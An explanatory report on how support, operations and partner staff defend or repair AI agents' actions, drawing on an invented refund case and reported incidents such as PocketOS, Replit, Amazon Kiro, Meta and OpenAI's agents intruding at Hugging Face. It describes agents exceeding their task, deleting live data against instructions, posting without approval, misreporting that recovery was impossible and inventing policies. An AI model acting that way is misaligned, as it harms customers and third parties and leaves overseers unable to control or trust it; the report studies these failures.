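# Designing AI agents for the people who must defend or undo their actions

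## Who has to defend or undo what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, not just producing text. For example, a chatbot can tell a shopper how to claim a refund, while a refund agent reads the claim, looks up the order and sends the money. When the agent makes a mistake, someone has to explain the result to the people affected, and someone has to fix it. Often the people who do this had no part in deciding to use the agent, and some first hear of it through a complaint.

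A language model makes an agent's choices, but on its own it can only write text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools for actions such as searching the order database, issuing a refund or sending an email. A tool call is a request from the model to run one of those tools with particular inputs, such as an order number and an amount. The harness runs the call and returns the result, the model uses that result to choose the next call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome distinguishes an agent from a workflow.

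The word "agent" has no precise boundary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not define it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat being an agent as a matter of degree and look at how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much that is, which is one reason to start with the people involved.

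### The deploying team and everyone downstream

The deploying team is the group that put an agent into use and set its permissions. A downstream person is someone outside that group who must defend or undo what the agent did.

These terms group people differently from the legal ones. The AI Act defines a "deployer" as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, and a "provider" as whoever develops one and puts it on the market under its own name. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies those definitions to the parties in reported AI incidents. A retailer that runs a refund agent is legally a single deployer, but for clean-up its call-centre workers must be distinguished from the team that set the agent going, because they are downstream of that team.

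Wang and colleagues reviewed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and concluded that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the harm are often different people. Publicised failures are a skewed sample, and Wang and colleagues do not use them to estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, drew on 63 public papers and documents about agents and similarly concluded that whoever grants the permission is often not the one who later needs a remedy.

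### The refund agent

In an invented case, a retailer lets an agent handle refund claims overnight. The agent misreads a new refund policy, and by morning it has paid 400 claims that the policy excludes, at $60 each ($24,000 in all), and refused 150 claims that the policy covers. It has also emailed all 550 customers the outcome and set a flag on their records that staff and other software can read. Nothing crashed and every tool call did what the agent asked, so a dashboard that counts technical errors would show none.

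Defending an action means explaining and justifying it to a customer, manager, regulator or court, or conceding that it was wrong. Undoing an action means reversing it, or repairing its effects if nobody can reverse it.

The jobs require different information. A support worker who takes a call from one of the 150 customers with a valid claim needs to know what the agent decided about her, which rule it applied, whether the policy contains that rule, and what he is allowed to offer. He doesn't need the other 549 cases and, for privacy, probably shouldn't see them. The engineer who repairs the records needs all 550. Most urgently, she needs to know whether the agent is still running. She also needs the value each record held before the agent changed it and a list of the payments and emails that went out. She can find out later why the agent misread the policy.

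Shi and DiFranzo argue that one technical trace rarely serves every audience without translation. Developers need the full sequence of steps and errors, while an outsider may need only the action that affected them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. Public writing about agents explains the technical trace much better than what anyone can do with it. Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly described how the agent's steps could be monitored or traced, while 2 clearly described a way to recover from a bad action and 1 a way for a person to challenge it. A single coder did most of the sorting, and the figures measure only what an outsider can find out, since companies may well have controls they don't publish.

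The two jobs also depend on each other. A support worker can concede in a minute that a refusal was wrong, but if they tell the customer "You'll have your $60 by Friday", that is true only if somebody else sends the payment in time.

### The next morning

Support staff have to deal with the customers. The 150 people with valid claims hold a false email from the retailer, and staff must reopen each claim, check it against the policy and tell the customer the email was wrong. The 400 who got money they weren't due are harder to talk to. Some will call to ask whether they can keep it, and staff can't answer until a manager with authority over the money decides whether to try to recover $60 from each of them. In California, staff may soon have little time to find out what an agent did overnight, because from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot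 to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

Operations staff, who deal with the systems, would call what happened that night an incident, meaning an event that disrupts a service or causes harm and needs a coordinated response. The problem goes first to the engineer on call, who must respond to trouble as it comes up during her shift. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, describes the work as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating. The retailer's on-call engineer should probably stop the agent before she understands what went wrong, since it may be paying out more wrong refunds while she investigates. Then she has to establish the blast radius, which is everything that a single action or credential can affect. That may be far more than 550 customers.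 If the agent's login could change any customer record, she has to check the others too.

She will first think of a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. This could work for the flags if somebody saved the old values. Rolling the whole customer database back to the previous evening would also erase every legitimate change made since then, such as an address a customer corrected that morning. A rollback does nothing for the emails, because exact restoration, as *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines it, requires that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

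Once the service is stable, the staff write a postmortem, a review of the incident's causes and the changes that follow. O'Reilly's *Postmortem Culture* warns that the same incidents may keep recurring without some formal way of learning from them. In the refund case, the operations engineers have the freshest knowledge of the damage and can describe what the agent did to the records, but they did not configure it. They need the deploying team to explain the cause, because that team knows what instructions the agent had. The deploying team must also correct how the agent interprets the policy before anyone turns it on again.

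Partner organisations have no access to the agent. The retailer's payment company processed the 400 refunds as properly authorised instructions from a client in good standing. If the retailer now wants the money back, the payment company's staff must handle that request under their own rules, and perhaps explain it to a cardholder's bank, even though they cannot see the policy, the agent or any record of what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an agent working across company boundaries deals with counterparties whose systems and policies the deploying organisation does not control. Some banks have responded by blocking outside agents from customer accounts.

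The other difficulty for outside parties is that they may not have consented to the agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places an order and thereby changes the accounts of a vendor, a competitor and a manufacturer, none of whom took part in delegating the task. Support and operations staff can at least approach the deploying team directly, since they share an employer. An outside company needs another route, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for separate channels through which affected outsiders, both people and institutions, can get notice, contest an action and obtain a remedy.

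### What is different about inheriting an agent's work

People have always had to fix other people's mistakes. A human clerk could have misread the same policy, and a badly written program could have paid the same 400 refunds, so it is fair to ask what changes when an agent makes the mistake.

An agent works faster than the clerk and can act across more systems. A clerk who got the policy wrong would have worked through the claims one at a time, and a colleague might have noticed by the twentieth. An agent can finish before anybody looks. In April 2026, one deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Repair is also harder when an agent acts across several systems. The refund agent touched payments, email and customer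 records in one task, and each of those systems may have a different owner and a different way of reversing a change. Shi and DiFranzo describe the typical result, in which one system can still undo its part but another has already sent a message.

An ordinary program can act as quickly and as widely as an agent, but it follows steps that somebody wrote down. An engineer who reads the code can usually find the line that issued a refund and work out which other customers it affected. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and it may choose some that nobody requested. Wang and colleagues recount how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

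*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often agents that write and run code overstep what they were asked to do. The study logged about 7,500 runs on 500 harmless tasks, each with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four products tested deleted it. Products that let the agent carry on without asking overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. One that stops to ask overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Everyday rates may differ, since every task contained a trap. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped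 in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt left this out, as real users' prompts usually do.

Newer models still do more than they are asked, though mostly in mild forms. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real coding sessions partway and had three recent models continue them. Most of the time, the models stayed within what the user had asked. Much of the excess is leftover files. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents left stray test and draft scripts in as many as 79 per cent of runs on one group of tasks. Even a low rate is a nuisance for a downstream person, because the agent's instructions are no longer a reliable guide to what it did. If nobody asked the refund agent to flag those 550 records, an engineer who works from its instructions will reverse the payments and reopen the claims,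 but won't think to look for the flags.

People who must defend or undo the work may also need to know why it was done. The clerk's colleagues could ring her at home, and she might explain the whole night by saying she thought the new policy started on Monday. A program has an author, or at least a file of notes and change requests, but an agent's work may have no author who remembers it, because a new session starts blank. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows the AI developer Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

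Anyone can still ask the agent why it acted, but the model will answer from whatever record survives, or from no record at all. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also generate the explanation used to justify it. A support worker who asks the refund agent why it turned down a valid claim could well get a polite, fluent restatement of the misreading that led to the rejection, and read it out to the customer.

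## Who repaired the damage in documented agent failures?

Real failures are harder to follow than the invented refund case because most public accounts come from one of the parties involved, and each party has a reputation to protect. It helps to ask of every case who deployed the agent, who had to deal with the result, what information those people had, how long they took to learn whether they could undo the damage, and who was blamed. Sometimes the person who started the agent also did the repairs. In other cases, the repairs were left to customers, a hosting company, or a business that had never agreed to deal with the agent.

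### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds while working on a routine task. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, most of them car rental firms, which use it for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Some can't operate without it. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over 30 hours later, when he still didn't know whether he would get the data back.

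The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk drive. The volume was hosted by Railway, the company that stores PocketOS's data, and deleting it required a token, a long password that one program sends to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system accepted the command to delete it without asking for confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

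Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and Crane found that his were gone. His newest usable copy was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Every reservation from the past three months had vanished, along with every new customer account. Crane spent the day helping his customers slowly rebuild their bookings by hand from calendar entries, confirmation emails, and payment histories at Stripe, which processes their card payments. A payment record shows that somebody paid and how much, but it may well not show which car they were expecting.

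Crane also restored the three-month-old copy, which got the rental firms running again, but with large gaps in their data. Firms that had signed up since the copy was made had no account in the restored database, yet they were still in Stripe, which kept billing them. He expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix.

PocketOS had deployed the agent, so Crane was repairing damage from his own company's tool. The rental staff were fully downstream. They had not chosen the agent, probably didn't know it existed, and could not repair the database. They could only apologise to the person at the counter and search through emails.

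Crane knew the exact command, the volume and the token that the agent had used, which was a lot of information by the standards of these cases. He did not know whether a copy of the data survived anywhere, and only Railway could tell him. Within ten minutes he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered.

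The wait itself created extra work. Crane had to assume the worst, so he and his customers spent Saturday reconstructing records that turned out to still exist. If he had known on Friday evening that the data was coming back, he could have told the rental firms to use paper for the weekend and leave the old records alone, or committed everyone to rebuilding if he had known it was gone for good.

On Monday 27 April he posted that Cooper had messaged him to say Railway had recovered the data. Apparently all of it was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Someone then presumably had to reconcile it with whatever the rental firms had entered by hand since Friday.

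### Railway's side of the story

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on the command and its immediate effect but differ on how much protection existed at the time. That disagreement explains much of why nobody could answer Crane's question.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Deletions requested through Railway's programming interface, or API, took effect immediately, and the requester could not undo them. The agent used the API. Railway already had a safeguard that would have made this a minor nuisance, but had not applied it to the route that agents use. It has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

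Crane believed that Railway had kept only one kind of backup, inside the deleted volume. Abdelwahab describes two kinds. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The API deletion also removed the items attached to the volume, which made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane's conclusion was reasonable, because the backups were gone according to the documentation, the screen seemed to confirm it, and nobody at Railway told him otherwise. Abdelwahab doesn't explain why Railway needed more than 30 hours to say whether it could use its off-site copies.

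Crane complains that every Railway token has complete control and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that a token can already be limited to a single workspace or project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. The token on Crane's machine covered the whole account. Abdelwahab seems right on this point, since a token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the limits he describes restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted one that could only change web addresses. Only a separate system, which Railway built for outside apps, seems to offer such permissions. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind of token to create, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

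Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for the missing confirmation, the broad token and where it kept the backups. He deferred the question of the model's role. He said less about PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent copy of its own data outside Railway. Abdelwahab describes the agent as bypassing protections that Railway had already built, but accepts that the API needed one of them too. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. None of them blamed the rental staff, though customers who had paid for a car that morning dealt only with those staff.

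### Replit and a wrong answer about recovery

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a different coding agent gave its user an immediate but false answer. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was making an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain descriptions. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin described the episode on X as it unfolded.

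Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back, and the agent told him this was impossible in his case. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

Lemkin had started the agent and repaired the damage himself, so nobody downstream inherited the work. Like Crane, whose hosting company didn't know whether her data could be recovered, he depended on a poorly informed source, in his case the agent that had just done the damage and had no reliable knowledge of Replit's backups. A less stubborn user might have accepted the agent's answer and begun to rebuild from nothing, or told customers that their data was gone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate development databases from live ones and make projects easier to restore.

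### Amazon and the argument over "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services tool that shows cloud-computing customers what they are spending, was interrupted in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with it told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

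Amazon published a rebuttal calling the cause user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that the company received no customer inquiries about it.

The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Amazon acknowledged to the Financial Times that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence. It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources said the engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would. So the agent chose the deletion, and the permissions allowed it. Gizmodo responded that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did.

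How an organisation classifies an incident affects how it tries to prevent a repeat. If it blames user error, it will tighten permissions and add reviewers. Amazon did both by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. But the organisation then has less reason to ask why the agent tried to fix a problem by deleting an environment, or whether it would do so again wherever permissions allow. Blaming only the agent would also be a mistake, because it would leave the permissions unchanged.

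Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times says who restored the service or when those people learned that they could restore it. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders know about Kiro's role only because employees disclosed it.

Those employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, the chatbot Q Developer. Amazon at first told the Financial Times that the cause was user error "in both instances" and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier event stayed inside the company, but they leave an outsider unsure what happened.

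A later episode suggests that even insiders may lose track of an agent's role. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference disappeared from the document before the staff meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. That may be right, and there can be good reasons to correct a draft. Still, an engineer who read only the final version would not have known to ask what an agent had changed.

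### Meta and the employee who took an agent's advice

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which drew on reporting by The Information. The agent altered nothing itself, but an employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours afterwards sensitive company and user data was open to staff who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the event Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

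The engineer had put the agent to work, but the employee who followed its advice made the change that exposed the data and was the first to face the consequences. A Meta spokesperson said that the post was labeled as AI-generated, according to Particle.news' *Meta Probes Sev 1 Security Incident After Rogue Internal AI Exposed Data*, a machine-written news summary. If so, readers could tell that a model had written the answer, but not that the engineer had never approved it. A colleague might reasonably assume that a person had reviewed an answer before it was posted on a company forum.

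Closing off the access took under two hours, but that repaired only part of the damage, because anyone who had already read a document would still know what it said. The responders also had to find out whether anyone had looked. Particle.news cites insiders who said Meta's systems had logged the access, which would have let staff check. Meta told The Verge, in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), that "no user data was mishandled".

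Meta also pointed out that a human could have given the same bad advice. But a colleague who posts an answer can be asked how she tested it. Here, the engineer whose agent posted the answer hadn't chosen to publish it and may not have known that anyone was relying on it.

### Hugging Face and another company's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's internal systems, and its staff had to clean up after a deployment they had no part in. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

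Before the staff could repair anything, they had to establish what the agents had touched. Their log held more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. People would have taken days to read it, so the staff turned to AI models, starting with commercial ones. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the analysis required submitting the attacker's real commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines and finished in hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from passing to another company.

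Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the final reconstruction covered 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face sorted into 6,280 groups. Even with duplicates grouped, a team has a lot to understand before it can tell a customer that her data is safe.

Hugging Face staff rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised and replaced the credentials that the agents had reached. They then began replacing many other credentials in case they had missed some. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts for odd activity, which left a small share of the work to people who had even less to do with OpenAI's test.

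Some of the rebuilding may have been unnecessary, but the staff had no safe way to find out. While working on a security benchmark made up of hacking puzzles, OpenAI's agents left pieces of puzzle code across Hugging Face's systems. The code looked much like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's continuing access. Where the staff could not tell whether code was from a puzzle or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Someone who knew what the agents had been asked to do might have been able to separate the harmless code from the harmful, but nobody at Hugging Face had that information in the first days, when it would have saved the most work.

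OpenAI, which had deployed the agents, learned what they had done from Hugging Face, which was repairing the damage. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was eleven days after the first recorded action, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates to 9 July.

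OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had reached it too. Dubach lists five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database among the things the agents reached at Hugging Face, and notes that the company found no unauthorised change in any software it had released.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, and for $100 million in computing power to support cyber defence. OpenAI was already helping with the forensic work and promised a technical report, but by late July it had not publicly agreed to either request. Ticong (2026) explains in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that the traces matter because the target of an outside agent can see only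 what happened on its own systems, while the agent's operator holds the fuller record. Defenders may therefore have to rebuild systems before they get an explanation, and Ticong advises them to record their labour and other expenses from the first day.

Few people disputed who was to blame. Delangue told Fortune (2026) in August that he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs.

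### Cases since September 2026

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered them from Dropbox, a file-storage service, which had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. PocketOS's backups, by contrast, disappeared along with its volume. This difference had little to do with the agent in either case.

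Cross also describes a September incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. Its instructions were to change only a test copy, but a directory junction (a Windows folder that points to another folder) led it to misjudge where the copy ended. Any repair had to start from whatever copies already existed.

The third case may not have been an agent failure. In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, about five weeks before its premiere. According to the paper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. Örn (2026) reported the same day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did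 not know of any AI involvement. TV4's programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed a human factor and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that this did not rule out AI altogether. Within days, TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

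TV4's finding is the best evidence available, though TV4 has an interest in the answer. The raw footage survives but the edited version doesn't, so the editors have to cut the whole season again for a launch in 2027, whether an agent or a colleague caused the loss. If an agent did, the editors are a clear example of downstream people.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody can tell from these cases how often agents cause damage that other people must repair, partly because of how cases become public. Crane posted about PocketOS because he was angry and wanted help, Amazon's employees talked to a newspaper, and Baude is a well-known law professor. A firm whose agent does the same damage without a public victim or an unhappy employee can usually keep it private, and has good reasons to.

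Some companies don't know about their own agents' failures until they look for them. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked its records and found three unrelated examples of its models doing much the same thing, according to Fortune's August report. OpenAI has also kept looking. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since July, OpenAI calls Hugging Face the "most severe activity of this kind" that it has identified so far, which implies that it has found milder cases. A rise in reported incidents over a few months could therefore mean that agents are failing more, that more people are using them, or only that companies have started to search their logs.

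Incident databases are useful for finding public cases, but they repeat errors from early news reports and sometimes add their own. The OECD entry for PocketOS, which is labelled as AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery three days later. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), identifies the agent as "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had told The Verge only that its tool was "similar in nature to OpenClaw", a popular open-source agent. Such errors matter less to a reader who wants an example than to one who is counting permanent losses or wants to know which products fail most. An entry on the Swedish case written on 14 October and never updated would record an AI incident that, according to the broadcaster's own investigation, did not happen.

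Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but the bigger problem is that even if every entry is accurate, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. The 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if agents had carried out a million comparable tasks in that time, and about one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. The first rate would alarm most operations managers and the second might well please them, but the collection is equally consistent with both.

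Comparing agents with people also requires a count of the damage that staff and ordinary software do in the same kinds of work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures, and it may be the only party that could check. Its largest recent failure, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took down many well-known services, isn't evidence against agents either. The company traced it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A list of AI incidents leaves out such failures, however much repair work they cause.

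The public cases are also skewed towards deletions, because these are sudden, easy to describe and often followed by a startling apology from the agent. The overnight refunds would make a poor news story. A support team that spends a week correcting wrong refusals has no reason to announce it, and the customers, who each see a single mistake, cannot know about the other 149. Companies' own support tickets are probably the best source for counting such cases, provided the staff who closed them knew an agent was involved and had somewhere to record it.

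## What happens when support staff must answer for an agent's decision?

When an AI agent refuses a customer a refund, she wants to know why, whether the decision is final and what she can do about it. The support worker who takes her call may be unable to tell her. He can see the result, but often not the facts the agent used, and he may need a manager's approval to change anything. He has to either defend a decision he doesn't understand or question his employer's system in front of the customer.

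### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-documented dispute of this kind was over about 650 Canadian dollars and involved a chatbot that could only give information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

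*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that during months of emails with the airline, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link in the chatbot's answer, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada at some point offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept, but it refunded nothing. The decision doesn't show whether the representative had the authority to issue a refund. Even with the admission, Moffatt needed another year and a tribunal ruling to get the money.

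Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that although a chatbot is interactive, it is still part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything there. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

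He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. On 14 February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

An employee represented Air Canada in the case and seems to have had little evidence to present. Moffatt had a screenshot, but the airline gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, no copy of the contract terms it relied on and no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any evidence about the fare would not have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered hearing from a representative by phone. The employee may have had the documents and not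 filed them, or may never have received them.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. The email, quoted by eWeek, called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature".

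In this case, the AI was doing the support staff's job of answering for what had happened. When a customer asked for the reason, the bot cited a company rule limiting devices. The mistake was hard to spot because many software companies have similar limits, and customers believed it. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count.

Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, corrected the error on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, adding that customers were free to use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, a repost of a report from The Register, shows that he made this correction while still investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. The cause turned out to be a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which events occur, and it appeared on slow connections.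 The company fixed it, refunded the developer who had reported the problem and began to label AI-written support emails.

Truell could do all this because he helped run the company. He knew its policies, or could find them out in minutes, and he didn't need permission to contradict a support email. A support employee who doubted Sam's answer would have needed to find somebody like him first.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

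Support staff also need enough time to look into a complaint, which depends on how many staff there are. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

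Staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the employees. They could keep their jobs, move within the bank or still take redundancy.

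The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because a bot can handle 2,000 a week while demand grows by more than that. The saving was small, at about nine calls per working day for each of 45 full-time jobs. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, puts the contact centre's volume at about 50,000 phone calls a day, so 2,000 a week would be less than one per cent. The two figures come from different dates and may cover different teams, but a modest rise in demand could have cancelled out the bot's contribution. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

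The error was in the staffing forecast, and none of these accounts includes a claim that the voice bot gave customers wrong answers. The people left to answer the phones would have had to deal with the consequences of the bad forecast. A worker with a long queue of callers has little time to find out why a machine turned one of them down.

The bank has since replaced its older systems with a platform it built with Microsoft. According to Tarre, a bot answers simple questions, fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests they are vulnerable go to a human specialist. The specialist receives the context of the conversation, and an AI assistant helps with summaries and suggested replies. The bank reports that about 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 ended within the messaging channel. This figure doesn't measure how many customers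 got a correct answer, and the bank has not published that share.

### Taking over from an agent

If bots take the simple questions, the people who remain should get harder ones, which is what Commonwealth Bank intends. There is less evidence on how this affects the workers. The largest study, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

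For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of the workers an agent that could handle certain standard problems by itself. These workers supervised the agent's chats and dealt with all other customers themselves. Monitoring software called in the supervising worker if a problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer sounded frustrated, and workers could also step in earlier. The other 345 workers handled everything without the agent.

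A person had to take over 65 per cent of the agent's chats. With today's agents, people would probably have to take over less often for technical reasons. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

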